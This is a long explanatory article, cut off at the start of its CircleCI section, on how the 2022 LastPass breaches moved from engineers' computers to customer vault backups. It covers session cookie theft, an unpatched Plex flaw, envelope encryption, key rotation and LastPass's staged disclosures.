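# The LastPass and CircleCI breaches: from an engineer's computer to production secrets

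## How an engineer's computer comes to hold the keys to production

The LastPass and CircleCI breaches were two thefts of customer data in 2022, both carried out through computers that engineers used for work. In August and September, an intruder who had broken into the computers of two LastPass engineers copied backups of customers' password vaults. In December, malware on a CircleCI engineer's laptop stole a logged-in session, which, CircleCI reports, let an intruder copy customers' secrets and the keys that encrypted them. A secret is any value that grants access to a system or decrypts data, such as a password, key or token. Production means the live systems and data that serve customers, as opposed to the development systems where engineers write and test software.

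LastPass sells a password manager, an application that keeps a person's passwords, payment details and notes in an encrypted "vault" that opens with one master password. At the time of the breach it had about 1.9 million users in the UK alone, according to *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), a decision by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. CircleCI holds its customers' secrets as a by-product of selling continuous integration. CircleCI's *What is continuous integration (CI)?* describes this as an automatic sequence in which a customer's developer submits a code change, CircleCI's machines build the program and run the tests, and, if the tests pass, the machines can send the new version straight to the customer's production systems. A job that installs software in a customer's cloud account needs credentials to log in there. CircleCI asks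 customers to store these with it as environment variables, named values that it passes to each job when the job starts.

### What a login leaves on the computer

A few engineers at each company must be able to repair the live database or restore a backup, so they have credentials that most of their colleagues lack. They use these credentials from an ordinary computer, usually through a browser.

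The engineer logs in with a password and then a second proof, such as a code from a phone or a touch on a hardware key. With this multi-factor authentication (MFA), a stolen password does not open the account by itself. Many companies also use single sign-on (SSO), which lets the engineer log in once to a central service, the identity provider. That service then confirms the engineer's identity to the code store, the cloud console and the other internal applications.

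*Session Management*, part of the digital identity guidelines that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes for federal agencies, gives both a practical and a security reason not to require a full login for every page. Repeated logins are inconvenient, and people who must keep presenting their credentials look for workarounds. The service therefore issues a session token when the login succeeds. This is a random value of at least 64 bits under NIST's rules, which the browser usually keeps in a cookie and sends with every later request. The service checks the token instead of asking for the password and second proof again, so anyone who presents an ordinary session token gets the access it grants.

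Malware on the engineer's computer does not need to defeat MFA, because it can copy the session cookie after the engineer logs in. *Steal Web Session Cookie* (2019), an entry in the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, explains that cookies are stored on disk and in the browser's memory. A program running on the machine can read them there and send them to the intruder's server. The intruder then loads the cookie into another browser and, as MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2020) explains, can use the site as that user while the session stays active.

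A stronger second factor, such as a hardware key, does little to stop malware on the engineer's computer from stealing the session cookie, because the malware can copy the cookie after the engineer has logged in. MITRE recommends hardware keys against a different attack, in which a fake website relays the login to the real one and intercepts the cookie on its way back.

SSO makes session theft more valuable, since one stolen session at the identity provider can open many applications. It also makes access harder to cut off. NIST points out that the identity provider and each application manage their sessions separately, so ending one leaves the others running. When an application's session expires, the identity provider's session may still be active, and the application can use it to confirm the user's identity again without another login.

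Malware can also steal what an intruder needs to log in. A keylogger records what the user types, including passwords. Many services let a user mark a computer as trusted, then store a trusted-device cookie on it so that they do not ask for MFA there again. An intruder with the password and a copy of that cookie can log in from another computer without completing MFA. NIST's guidelines, which private companies do not have to follow, forbid "remember my browser" features as a substitute for authentication, with a narrow exception for resuming a session that has gone idle but has not reached its overall time limit.

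Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger of Google write in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) that no software-only measure reliably stops sophisticated malware from copying cookies, on any operating system. With their system, Chrome creates a pair of keys in the computer's security chip, which keeps the private key from leaving. The website issues only short-lived cookies and renews them when Chrome proves it still has the private key, so a cookie copied to another machine soon expires. Google began offering this to the public in Chrome for Windows in April 2026, years after both breaches, and turned it on by default for users of Workspace, its office suite, on 28 May (Google, *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, 2026). An intruder working through the infected computer itself can still use the chip, and Ackerman and colleagues describe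 extending the protection across SSO logins as work in progress.

### A locked file, its key, and the key to the key

Besides requiring logins, companies encrypt data at rest, storing it in scrambled form so that a copied disk or backup is unreadable without the key. They must then protect the key, usually by encrypting it too.

Suppose a company locks a file, F, containing its customer list with key A and puts the result, Encrypt(A, F), in cloud storage. It then locks key A with a second key, B, and puts that result, Encrypt(B, A), in the folder with its source code. A thief who copies both the locked file and the locked key still can't read either without key B. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, calls this envelope encryption and tells customers that they can safely keep the locked key beside the data.

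But the company sometimes has to open its own file, so B must exist somewhere in readable form. If an engineer keeps B on a slip of paper in a desk drawer, the customer list is only as safe as the drawer. Whoever finds the slip can unlock A with B, then F with A, however strong the encryption is. If the company locks B with a third key, C, then C must be readable somewhere instead. AWS states the general rule that one key must remain in plaintext, however many layers there are.

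A hardware module is a better place to keep the last key than a drawer. AWS rents out modules that never release the key unencrypted. An application sends the encrypted Key A to the module and gets it back decrypted. A thief then needs a credential with permission to make that request, and this credential may also be on somebody's computer. Once decrypted, Key A also has to stay in the memory of the program that reads the file for as long as the program needs it. If a service reads encrypted data all day, readable keys can be found in its memory at any time.

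LastPass's backups followed this pattern. The company kept them in S3, Amazon's storage service, and supplied the key that Amazon used to encrypt and decrypt them, called the SSE-C key (server-side encryption with a customer-provided key). Downloading a readable backup required both that key and an AWS access key, a credential that lets its holder call Amazon's services. LastPass stored the SSE-C key, encrypted, with its source code. The ICO found that the key to decrypt it, B in the example, was in the work vaults of four senior employees. A password vault is a good place to keep such a key, but it is only as secure as its owner's master password and the computer on which they type it.

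Inside the backup, customers' vaults had another layer of encryption. A user's device creates the key by running the master password through a one-way function many times (100,100 by default in 2022), which slows down anyone trying to guess the password. LastPass never receives the master password or the key, so it cannot read the data this layer protects. Only the backup's own encryption protected customers' billing addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers and the addresses of websites for which they had saved passwords.

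CircleCI could not have copied that design. Its jobs run without a customer present to type a password, so the company must be able to decrypt the stored values itself. CircleCI's *Your security is our priority* states that it encrypts environment variables at rest and in transit and injects them when a job runs. According to CircleCI's *Introduction to environment variables*, the web application never shows a value again after the customer has set it. This keeps the secrets from someone browsing the settings page, but someone inside CircleCI's production systems can reach both the encrypted data and the means to decrypt it.

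### How long a secret lasts, and whose computer it is on

A stolen secret is more useful to an attacker the longer it works, and passwords and AWS access keys are typically long-lived. A CircleCI tutorial compares such credentials to a physical key, which opens the door until somebody changes the lock. A company can stop stolen copies from working by rotating the secret, which means replacing it with a new one. CircleCI's *Security overview* advises customers to rotate secrets regularly, store as few as they can, and give each one only the permissions the build needs. According to the tutorial, rotation takes engineers' time, so companies always have a reason to put it off.

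Short-lived secrets expire on their own. CircleCI's *Using OpenID Connect tokens in jobs* describes one way to use them. The customer sets up its cloud provider to accept a token that CircleCI generates for the job, so CircleCI stores no permanent cloud credential that could be stolen. But the distinction between short-lived and long-lived secrets is not always clear. NIST warns that access tokens, which let an application act on a user's behalf, can remain valid long after the user's session has ended. CircleCI also said that one engineer's regular duties included generating production access tokens, and anyone who can impersonate such an engineer can generate a new token whenever one expires.

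Layered keys complicate rotation. Suppose the company in the example fears that B is at risk, so it decrypts A, encrypts it again with a new key, and discards B. A thief who copied the source code a week earlier still has the old version, Encrypt(B, A). If the thief later finds the old B somewhere, such as in a forgotten note or an old backup, they can recover A, which still opens the file. The company can prevent this only by replacing A and encrypting the file again with its replacement, and even that doesn't protect copies of the file the thief already has. Deciding what to rotate after a theft therefore requires judging what the thief may get hold of later.

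Much of this depends on the computer the engineer uses to type and log in. NIST defines a managed device as one with a management agent, software that lets the employer's IT staff discover, maintain and control it. On such a machine the employer can install updates and look for malware. It can also refuse logins from any computer it has not enrolled, which MITRE recommends because a stolen cookie then fails when an intruder uses it on another computer. Managed laptops still get malware, but the employer has few of these powers over a personal computer. The owner decides what to install and when to update it, and a browser extension or game unrelated to work can run alongside the work login.

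LastPass allowed employees, including senior ones with access to its most sensitive credentials, to open their work vaults on personal devices. Employees also had a free personal account, and the ICO found that they commonly linked it to their work vault, using a feature that LastPass had been promoting to business customers since May 2019. After linking, one master password opened both, so an engineer who typed it at home to look up the login for an online shop was also typing the password to the work vault.

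## August 2022: a LastPass developer's laptop and the encrypted key in the source code

The LastPass breach began on a company-managed MacBook Pro issued to a software developer. An intruder got into the laptop on 8 August 2022, according to a timeline by the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. From there, the intruder reached LastPass's cloud-based development environment and copied source code and internal documents. LastPass kept no customer data in that environment, but the stolen code contained an encrypted copy of the SSE-C key used to encrypt backups of customers' data.

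On 11 August, Amazon's GuardDuty, which monitors AWS accounts for suspicious activity, raised an alert after the developer's account tried to run commands in Identity and Access Management, the part of AWS that controls permissions. The ICO found that the account did not have permission to run them. LastPass's security team could not confirm that the activity was legitimate, so it asked other teams for help through three email distribution lists. The company opened a formal investigation on 12 August and brought in Mandiant, an American firm that investigates breaches, on 13 August. LastPass's own report, quoted in TechTarget's *LastPass breach tied to hack of engineer's home computer*, dates the alert to 12 August.

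The intruder set off the alert by trying to do something the developer could not do. The developer's permissions allowed copying code, and LastPass reported that the intruder neither gained nor needed any more. An intruder who had only read and copied files would have been much harder to distinguish from a programmer at work.

### Following the developer in

LastPass already required employees working remotely to connect to its internal network from a company laptop, through the company's encrypted virtual private network (VPN), and to complete MFA. These rules stop a thief who has a stolen password and some other computer, but they did not stop an intruder who was already on the company laptop.

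After the developer logged in with a company username and password and completed MFA, the intruder used the access that the login had opened. LastPass called this "tailgating", after the practice of following someone through a secure door they have just unlocked. The intruder used this method to enter the development environment through both the corporate VPN and a dedicated connection to that environment.

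LastPass did not explain publicly how the intruder took over the login. In *LastPass source code breach*, an analysis for the security company Sophos, Ducklin (2022) assumed that the intruder stole a session cookie, or extracted an authentication token from the developer's network traffic or the laptop's memory, and so never needed the developer's password or MFA code. This is a guess, but it fits the way malware usually gets past MFA.

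To avoid detection, the intruder also connected through commercial VPN services, which relay traffic through their own servers and so disguise where a connection starts. They tampered with the laptop's endpoint detection and response agent, a security program that looks for signs of malware and reports them to the employer, and the agent did not raise an alarm. According to LastPass's report, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, the laptop otherwise had the company's standard applications and security controls.

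LastPass collected and examined the laptop but never found out how the intruder got in. The intruder had removed or disguised traces of their activity, and an operating system upgrade that happened to be scheduled for the same days overwrote logs and other evidence. Ducklin listed the usual possibilities, including unpatched software, a phishing link, a careless download and a tampered component in code the developer relied on. Without knowing the route, LastPass could not be sure its new defences would block it.

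Because of the missing logs, the investigation also could not determine the full extent of what the intruder had done, according to the ICO. LastPass therefore had to decide which secrets to replace without a complete list of what the intruder had seen.

### What was in the stolen code

The intruder copied 14 of LastPass's roughly 200 source code repositories, which store a program's code and its history. They also read technical documentation, including internal forums that described how the development environment worked. LastPass's chief executive, Karim Toubba (2023), adds in the update *03-01-2023* that the repositories contained internal scripts with company secrets and certificates.

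Some of these secrets were in plaintext, so the thief could use them at once. The digital certificates, which systems use to prove their identity to each other, belonged to the development environment. Other credentials, for production functions including backup, were encrypted.

LastPass also checked whether the intruder had changed any code, since a hidden change to a password manager could have exposed its users directly. It compared its source code with its production builds and found no sign of tampering. Developers could not move code from the development environment into production themselves; a separate team did that, and only after review and testing. Ducklin found LastPass's account believable on this point, and nothing that emerged later contradicts it.

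LastPass's source code contained encrypted production credentials because of how the company set up its servers. It used a tool that installs and configures machines automatically from scripts in a central repository. Those scripts need passwords and keys, so LastPass encrypted the production values with a module of the tool and kept them in the repository with the code. Anyone who copied the repository therefore got the encrypted values too.

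### Three items for one backup

To download and read the backups, a thief needed the SSE-C key, the key that decrypted it, and an AWS access key. LastPass kept them in different places.

| Item | What it did | Where LastPass kept it | Position after the first intrusion | When LastPass replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSE-C key | Locked and unlocked the backups in Amazon's S3 storage | In a source code repository, encrypted | The intruder had an encrypted copy | During the six-week rebuild of the development environment |
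| Decryption key | Unlocked the SSE-C key | In the corporate vaults of four senior engineers, and on a restricted internal platform | Not in the stolen code | During the same rebuild |
| AWS access key | Allowed its holder to call Amazon's storage service | In a corporate vault, not in the source code | Not in the stolen code | 16 to 18 August |

LastPass calls an employee's work vault a "corporate vault". Its account, as quoted by TechTarget, describes the restricted platform as "segregated and secured". An intruder could have taken the decryption key either from that platform or from a set of shared folders in the corporate vaults.

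Anyone who had only the stolen code therefore still needed the decryption key and the AWS access key. The ICO found both in the corporate vault of the engineer whom the intruder later targeted. LastPass, as reported by Cybersecurity Dive, described shared folders that held notes with access keys and decryption keys. An intruder who already had the source code could get everything else by opening a single engineer's vault.

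Separating the items would have helped only if a thief had to break into a different place for each. LastPass could have kept the AWS access key where holders of the decryption key could not reach it, or the decryption key where no single person's password would unlock it. It did keep the SSE-C key apart from the other two, but the intruder took it in encrypted form in August.

### What LastPass replaced, and what it left

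LastPass shut down the development environment, destroyed it and built a new one over six weeks. It gave the developer a new laptop and new login credentials. Meanwhile its response team listed the credentials, secrets and passwords that the intruder might have obtained, and decided which to rotate first.

The team first rotated the secrets that were in plaintext in the stolen repositories. Between 16 and 18 August it also rotated the AWS access keys, although these had not been in the repositories. It did not rotate the SSE-C key at this point. LastPass believed that the stolen encrypted copy of it would stay unreadable, because the decryption key was outside the repository, in the vaults of only four senior people.

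A team with limited time would have reason to put the encrypted SSE-C key lower on the list. An intruder can use a plaintext password at once, but an encrypted key is useless without another secret, which neither the developer nor the intruder had. Replacing the SSE-C key is also more work than replacing an access key, because the backups must then be encrypted again.

LastPass acted on the assumption that the four vaults were out of reach, but this was already false. On 12 August, the day the formal investigation opened, an intruder compromised the home computer of one of the four engineers and captured the master password to that engineer's vault. The ICO has seen no evidence that one person or group carried out both intrusions, although LastPass came to treat them as a single campaign.

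The dates also show why rotating the AWS access keys did not help. LastPass finished the rotation on 18 August. According to the ICO, an unauthorised person opened the engineer's corporate vault on 19, 20 and 22 August and exported its contents on the 20th, while Amazon's logs show the copying of backups starting on the 19th. If LastPass had retired all the old access keys by then, any earlier copies were useless and the intruder must have been using a new key. The engineer's vault contained a working access key, along with the key that decrypted the SSE-C key.

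If LastPass had rotated the SSE-C key and re-encrypted the backups in those same three days, the copy of the key in the stolen code would have been out of date. An intruder with the contents of the vault would then have needed a copy of the new encrypted key from a development environment that LastPass had already closed to them, unless the vault also contained the new SSE-C key. LastPass had about a week between the alert and the first copying that the ICO records. The ICO accepted that the two intrusions came only hours apart and that this limited what the company could do to prevent the second.

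LastPass eventually changed the SSE-C key during the rebuild, even though it still believed that the old one was safe. It first set up a new server for its configuration tool, re-encrypted the stored credentials with a new key and moved its machines to the new server. If the rebuild began in mid-August, it ended in late September, and the intruder went on copying backups until 22 September.

Some of what the intruder took, such as documents explaining how LastPass's systems fit together, could not be replaced the way a password can. In March 2023 Toubba wrote that information from the first intrusion had been used to identify targets for the second. The intruder went after one of only four people who had the decryption key. LastPass had counted the small number of keyholders as a protection, but it also gave the intruder a short list of targets.

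### What LastPass told its customers

LastPass made its first public statement on 25 August, two weeks after the alert. In that statement, reproduced in *12-22-2022* (Toubba, 2022), LastPass said an intruder had used a single compromised developer account to take portions of source code and some proprietary technical information. The company said it had contained the incident and its products were operating normally. It had seen no evidence that the intruder had reached customer data or encrypted vaults, and it recommended no action by users or administrators.

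Customers passed this advice on. *LastPass*, a notice from UCLA Information Security, told readers that LastPass required no action from them at that time.

On 15 September Toubba announced that the investigation was complete. He said the intruder had been active for four days in August, and that LastPass had found no evidence of activity outside that period or of any access to customer data or vaults. According to Toubba, the intruder could not have reached them because the development environment was physically separate from production and had no direct connection to it, it held no customer data, and LastPass did not have the master passwords needed to decrypt customers' vaults.

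Each reason was accurate, but none of them covered the backups. LastPass kept those in Amazon's cloud, not in its production data centres, so a thief with the right keys could read them without going through production. The development environment held no customer data, but it contained an encrypted copy of one of those keys. The master passwords did not protect customer details that were secured only by the backup's own encryption.

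Neither statement mentioned that the stolen code contained credentials, in plaintext or encrypted. The public wording, "source code and technical information", gave customers no reason to ask about keys. LastPass disclosed the credentials in its reports of February and March 2023. A customer who had known in August that the thief had an encrypted key to the backups could have asked where the decryption key was and whether LastPass had changed the stolen one.

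The claim that there was no evidence of further activity was also weaker than it sounded. The intruder had tampered with the laptop's security software and covered their tracks, and the system upgrade had destroyed logs, so LastPass would have expected to find little evidence even if the intruder had done more. Toubba still ended the September notice by assuring customers that "your personal data and passwords are safe in our care".

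Ducklin, working from the same notice, praised LastPass for admitting that it did not know how the intruder had got in. Ducklin concluded that the breach was LastPass's problem to deal with, because the attack had not reached any customer passwords. According to the ICO's dates, the intruder had been copying the backups for almost four weeks by 15 September.

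## August to November 2022: a LastPass engineer's home computer and the customer backups

The keys missing from the stolen source code came from a senior development operations (DevOps) engineer in the United States, one of the staff who kept LastPass's servers and backups running. The ICO found that on 12 August 2022 an intruder broke into this engineer's home desktop computer through Plex, a media program the engineer used privately. The intruder installed a keylogger, captured the engineer's master password, copied a trusted-device cookie and opened the corporate vault. The vault held both missing keys, which were the last things the intruder needed to download readable backups from Amazon.

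### A flaw that Plex had fixed two years earlier

Plex Media Server turns a home computer into a private library of films, music and photographs that its owner can open from other devices. The owner manages the library through an online Plex account. Plex's Camera Upload feature lets a phone send photographs to a folder on the server.

According to *Security*, Plex's advisory on the flaw, an attacker with administrator access could use Camera Upload to run programs on the server. The attacker could send a command that moved the server's data directory, where Plex keeps its own working files, so that it overlapped with a folder that accepted camera uploads. A malicious file sent as a photograph would then land among files the server trusted, and the server would load it and run the code inside. Running programs of one's choice on a computer without physical access to it is called remote code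 execution.

The flaw, CVE-2020-5741, affects Plex on Windows, according to *CVE-2020-5741 Detail* (2020), its entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The Hacker News (2023) reported that the security company Tenable told Plex about the flaw in March 2020 and that Plex released a fix on 7 May 2020. The database entry followed a day later. The fix had therefore been available for two years and three months when the intruder broke in. Plex said the engineer never installed it and that the fixed version was "roughly 75 versions ago", counting back from March 2023, so some of those versions came out after the break-in.

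According to Plex's advisory, an attacker had to get into the server's Plex account before exploiting the flaw in the old version. Tenable's *CVE-2020-5741* (2020) scores the flaw 7.2 out of 10 and lists the attack as requiring high privileges but no action by the victim. GCVE's *CVE-2020-5741* (2020), another public database record, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that attackers cannot automate the attack. The intruder is therefore unlikely to have found the engineer by scanning the internet for old Plex servers. They must already have had the engineer's Plex login or some other way into the account.

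It is unknown how the intruder got the login. LastPass, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, said the intruder also used information from "a third-party breach", which it did not name. The Hacker News' *LastPass Reveals Second Attack* (2023) pointed to a breach at Plex, but that happened in late August, after the intruder was already on the engineer's computer. The Plex breach could explain the login only if the thieves had been in Plex's systems for some time before the company noticed. The engineer could also have used the same password on another site that leaked it, but this is a guess.

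In its public account, posted on 27 February 2023, LastPass described the software only as a "vulnerable third-party media software package". After reporters named Plex, the streaming company told The Record that LastPass had not contacted it (*Streaming service Plex unaware 'of any unpatched vulnerabilities' following LastPass report*). LastPass then confirmed to the journalist Dan Goodin that the engineer had been running an old, unpatched version and that this was not a zero-day attack, which uses a flaw with no fix yet. *LastPass breach update* (2023), a critical blog post that quotes this confirmation, argues that LastPass mentioned the outside software to shift the blame. On 10 March 2023, CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use, so anyone who used that list to choose urgent updates in 2022 would not have found Plex on it.

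### One master password for two vaults

The engineer opened both a personal LastPass vault and the corporate one on the home computer, and had linked the two accounts, as many LastPass employees did. Therefore, the next time the engineer opened either vault, even for personal use, the keylogger captured the password to both.

According to the ICO, if the engineer had kept the accounts separate, the intruder would have had to stay undetected until the engineer opened the corporate vault directly. The ICO accepts that this might still have happened. The engineer did open the corporate vault on that computer, so the intruder would probably have got the password eventually. But the delay could have mattered, because LastPass replaced the SSE-C key while rebuilding its development environment. If the engineer had opened the corporate vault only after that, the encrypted copy of the old key in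 the stolen code would no longer have unlocked new backups.

LastPass also required MFA on both accounts, using one-time codes that change every few moments. Its explanation of how the intruder got past them differs from the ICO's. In February 2023, LastPass wrote that the intruder captured the master password as the engineer typed it, "after the employee authenticated with MFA". That wording suggests the intruder needed only the password. In a 2023 article on the second intrusion, Sophos asked why opening the corporate vault had not required another code.

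According to the ICO, the login did require an MFA code, but the intruder avoided it with a stolen trusted-device cookie. The two accounts are compatible because they describe different logins. The engineer passed the MFA check on the home computer, where the keylogger recorded the password, and the intruder later logged in remotely using the cookie. The ICO's source is a letter that LastPass's lawyers sent in May 2023, so both accounts come from LastPass, about three months apart.

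### Why the company's network rules did not protect the vault

LastPass's rules for remote access, which required a company laptop and VPN, did not apply to the vaults, because its product is an internet service. A user can log in from any browser, download the encrypted vault and decrypt it there, and employees' corporate vaults worked the same way. *LastPass breach update* asked whether the company had approved the engineer's use of a home computer to access a corporate vault. The ICO found that LastPass's policy allowed it.

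Amazon's storage service is also on the internet and, unless a customer adds restrictions, accepts requests with a valid access key from anywhere. The intruder could therefore go from the home computer to the vault, and from the vault to the backups, without connecting to LastPass's network. The VPN protected the internal systems, but the backups and their keys were outside it.

LastPass had some control over employees' own devices. Anyone who wanted company email on a phone had to enrol the phone in Microsoft's management software, which let administrators erase company data from it remotely. Employees also had to enrol a phone before they could set up MFA. These measures did not let LastPass see what was running on a desktop computer at home.

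The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had warned of this risk in October 2021, in guidance quoted by the ICO on employees who use personal devices to open company services in a browser. It said that an employer can have no confidence in how secure such a device is, and that a compromised one could give an attacker the data on display in the browser, saved credentials and the "security tokens of accessed services". The intruder took two items of this kind from the engineer's computer, the master password and the trusted-device cookie.

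### A new key in a vault that the intruder could open

LastPass had finished replacing its AWS access keys on 18 August, but the engineer needed access to the new key, so LastPass stored it in the corporate vault. The intruder opened the vault the next day and exported its contents on 20 August.

Rotating a secret works only if the intruder cannot read the place where the new one is stored. LastPass did not yet know that the engineer's home computer was compromised, so it stored the replacement access keys where the intruder could read them.

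The ICO's dates leave some doubt about when the intruder first opened the vault. Its notice places the whole sequence, from the Plex flaw to the use of the cookie, on 12 August, but lists unauthorised access to the account only from 19 August. The intruder may have been able to log in for a week before doing so. Or they may have taken the old access key on 12 August and come back for the new one after LastPass replaced it. The access on 19 August came the day after the rotation finished, which fits the second explanation, but the notice does not give it.

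The intruder exported the engineer's own vault entries and the contents of shared folders, according to LastPass's description quoted in OIPC's *P2023-ND-014* (2023), a decision by Alberta's privacy regulator. The exported data included notes with access and decryption keys for the production backups, other cloud storage and "some related critical database backups".

### Which backups the intruder copied, and when

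The ICO, relying on Amazon's logs, dates the copying from 19 August to 22 September. LastPass gave a narrower range in March 2023, saying that the intruder copied five database "shards" (slices of a database split across several files) between 8 and 22 September. LastPass had made those backups on 20, 30 and 31 August and on 8 and 16 September.

Both accounts end on 22 September but give different start dates. LastPass may have counted only the five vault files, while the ICO counted everything the intruder took from the backup storage, such as the customer account records. The published dates are not enough to confirm this explanation, and the ICO's wording does not fit it neatly because the ICO includes the encrypted vault data in its longer period.

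The difference matters to people who closed their accounts that summer. *LastPass breach update* used LastPass's dates to conclude that anyone who had deleted their account before 20 August was safe. If the intruder was already copying on 19 August, they must have been taking an earlier backup, which makes that conclusion less certain. LastPass promised only that accounts created after the dates of the backups were unaffected. The stolen files could therefore include data from a customer who signed up in early September, after LastPass had announced the August intrusion.

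The copying also stopped at about the time LastPass's six-week rebuild would have ended. The new SSE-C key may have stopped it, since the intruder's copy of the old key would not have opened backups made with the new one. However, the ICO does not connect the new key to the end of the copying, and the intruder may have had enough data by then.

### One intruder or two

LastPass did not at first see the two break-ins as one campaign. Packet Storm's *LastPass Says Employees Home Computer Was Hacked And Corporate Vault Stolen* reports the company's explanation that the methods differed.

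The main evidence for a link is the SSE-C key. According to the ICO, the usable copy came from the source code, so whoever downloaded the backups either stole the code or got the key from someone who had. The dates also suggest a link. The intruder reached the developer's laptop on 8 August and the engineer's computer on 12 August. If the documents stolen from the development environment led the intruder to the engineer, the intruder had at most four days to choose a target, find the home computer and get into the Plex account.

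One group working quickly or two groups that shared what they knew could have done this, and the ICO has seen no evidence that settles which. By March 2023 LastPass still did not know who the intruder was or what they wanted, and it had received no demand.

### Alerts that went to the wrong list

For about five weeks the intruder copied backups without setting off an alarm. LastPass said its logging and alerts were on but did not immediately show anything unusual. The intruder was using the credentials of an engineer whose job involved the backups, and the ICO found that the intruder imitated the engineer's normal activity. Monitoring that looks for unusual behavior can easily miss this.

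Amazon's GuardDuty raised its first alert on 15 October, 23 days after the copying ended, and another on 22 October. As in August, the intruder had tried something the account did not normally do, but the published notice blacks out what it was.

LastPass's security operations centre could not confirm that the activity was legitimate, so it followed procedure and emailed "AWS-LastPass", a distribution list for the company's cloud infrastructure. The list included only one LastPass employee, a director of software development, and everyone else on it worked for GoTo.

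GoTo, formerly LogMeIn, sells remote-access and communication software. LastPass was part of the same company until 31 December 2021, when their owners split them into separate businesses with their own chief executives. Ten months later, the two still shared a cloud storage service, and LastPass was still forming its own incident team. The email's recipients misunderstood each other about who should investigate, and LastPass's wider security operations team did not learn of either alert until 2 November, 18 days after the first.

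In August, LastPass had opened a formal investigation one day after an alert. In October, the intruder remained active for 11 days after the first alert, until 26 October. A faster response could have ended that activity sooner, but it could not have prevented the theft of the backups that the ICO and LastPass say the intruder had copied by 22 September. The delay mattered mainly because customers could otherwise have started changing their passwords earlier.

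The date LastPass discovered the theft depends on what counts as discovery. Alberta's regulator records that LastPass was alerted on 2 November, but the company's breach report to the ICO stated that it had detected unusual activity on 27 November. By then its investigators had concluded that the intruder might have reached personal data. UK law gives a company 72 hours to report a breach after becoming aware that personal data is involved, and the ICO accepted that LastPass met this deadline when it reported on 30 November. Amazon confirmed on 15 December that the intruder had copied the backups.

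### Three disclosures

LastPass told its customers about the theft in stages, and each announcement was worse than the last. On 30 November 2022 the chief executive, Karim Toubba, wrote that someone had used information from the August intrusion to reach "certain elements of our customers' information". The data was in a cloud storage service that LastPass shared with GoTo. Toubba said customers' passwords were safely encrypted. On the same day, LastPass told the ICO that it did not think a high risk to individuals was likely.

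On 22 December, three months after the copying ended, LastPass disclosed that the intruder had a copy of customers' vaults. Toubba (2022), in *Notice of Security Incident*, explained that website addresses in the vaults were readable but usernames, passwords and notes were encrypted. Toubba wrote that customers with the default settings did not need to do anything, because guessing their master passwords would take "millions of years", and that those with weaker settings should consider changing the passwords stored in their vaults. *LastPass breach update* objected that LastPass had never forced older accounts to adopt the newer defaults, so a customer could have weak protection without having chosen it.

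In the December notice, Toubba also told business customers whose employees open LastPass through their employer's SSO that no action was needed. These employees have no master password to remember. LastPass encrypts their vaults with a hidden one, assembled from two or more random strings kept in different places, and Toubba wrote that the intruder had none of these strings.

That turned out to be wrong. On 1 March 2023, *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* (Toubba, 2023) disclosed that the intruder had also copied a database containing one of the strings, called K2. LastPass had encrypted this database, but the key was among the secrets stolen with the engineer's vault.

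The customer holds the other string, K1. *LastPass breach update*, drawing on an analysis by Chaim Sanders, says that K1 is the same for everyone at a company and that any employee can extract it. If so, an intruder with the stolen backups could infect the least protected employee computer at a company, take K1 and decrypt all of the company's vaults without guessing any passwords. LastPass had lost the backups in a similar way, through one engineer's home computer.

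The March update also gave customers the fullest account of what the intruder had taken. Toubba acknowledged that earlier communications had frustrated customers and accepted the criticism.

### What the backups contained

The ICO's figures cover people in the UK. The table puts them beside the categories that LastPass disclosed.

| Data | Could the intruder read it? | People in the UK |
|---|---|---|
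| Email addresses, and IP addresses of the devices customers used | Yes | 1,631,410 |
| Telephone numbers | Yes | 248,407 |
| Names | Yes | 159,809 |
| Physical addresses | Yes | 118,103 |
| Website addresses saved in vaults | Yes | No separate figure |
| Usernames, passwords, secure notes and form data in vaults | Only with the customer's master password | 1,216,107 |
| Business customers' company names and tax numbers | Yes | Outside the ICO's investigation |
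| Seeds for LastPass Authenticator, backup phone numbers for MFA, and K2 strings | Yes, with a key from the engineer's vault | No separate figure |

The backups also held LastPass's configuration data and secrets used to connect its service to other companies' software. LastPass said it did not store complete credit card numbers and kept no card information in this storage, although customers could have saved card details in their own vaults, where they were encrypted.

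LastPass encrypted only some of the fields in a vault, though many customers had thought it encrypted everything. *What data does LastPass encrypt* (2022), by the same blogger, describes how customers can download their own vault data and check. Passwords, usernames and notes were encrypted. Website addresses were only hex-encoded, meaning they were written in a different set of characters that anyone can convert back, and various other details were plain text.

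A list of saved websites shows where a person banks, shops and works. The ICO pointed out that a criminal could combine it with the person's email address to send convincing messages that appear to come from those sites. The list could also help a thief pick out the vaults most worth trying to open.

An authenticator seed is the secret from which an authenticator app calculates its one-time codes, so anyone with a copy can calculate the same codes. A customer whose seed was in the stolen database needed to replace it before MFA could again protect their LastPass login. MFA does not protect an encrypted vault that has already been copied, because the thief can try master passwords on their own computers for as long as they like without logging in.

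### Backups of production data, but not production

In March 2023 Toubba wrote that neither incident had involved unauthorised access to "production systems", and that the intruder had reached only "non-production development and backup storage environments". Three months earlier, he had said that the backup storage held backups of production data.

Both statements are accurate because LastPass used "production" to mean its own data centres, where its service ran, and not Amazon's cloud. As far as LastPass could tell, the intruder never entered those data centres.

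An intruder in the live systems might have changed customers' data, shut the service down or tampered with the software into which customers type their master passwords, none of which is possible with only a copy of a backup. But a copy of a customer's address or vault reveals as much as the original. A backup has to contain everything the company would need to restore its service, so it is as sensitive as the live database and needs the same protection.

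According to the same passage, neither incident was caused by a defect in a LastPass product, which is also true in a narrow sense. The intruder opened the engineer's vault using the linked accounts and the trusted-device cookie, both of which worked as LastPass had designed them.

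## December 2022 and January 2023: a stolen session at CircleCI

On 15 December 2022, Amazon confirmed that an intruder had copied LastPass's backups. The next day, malware infected a CircleCI engineer's laptop. The attacker took six days to get from that one laptop to customers' secrets. As far as CircleCI has reported, they needed no password because they copied a session that the engineer had already opened.

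### From the laptop to the production databases

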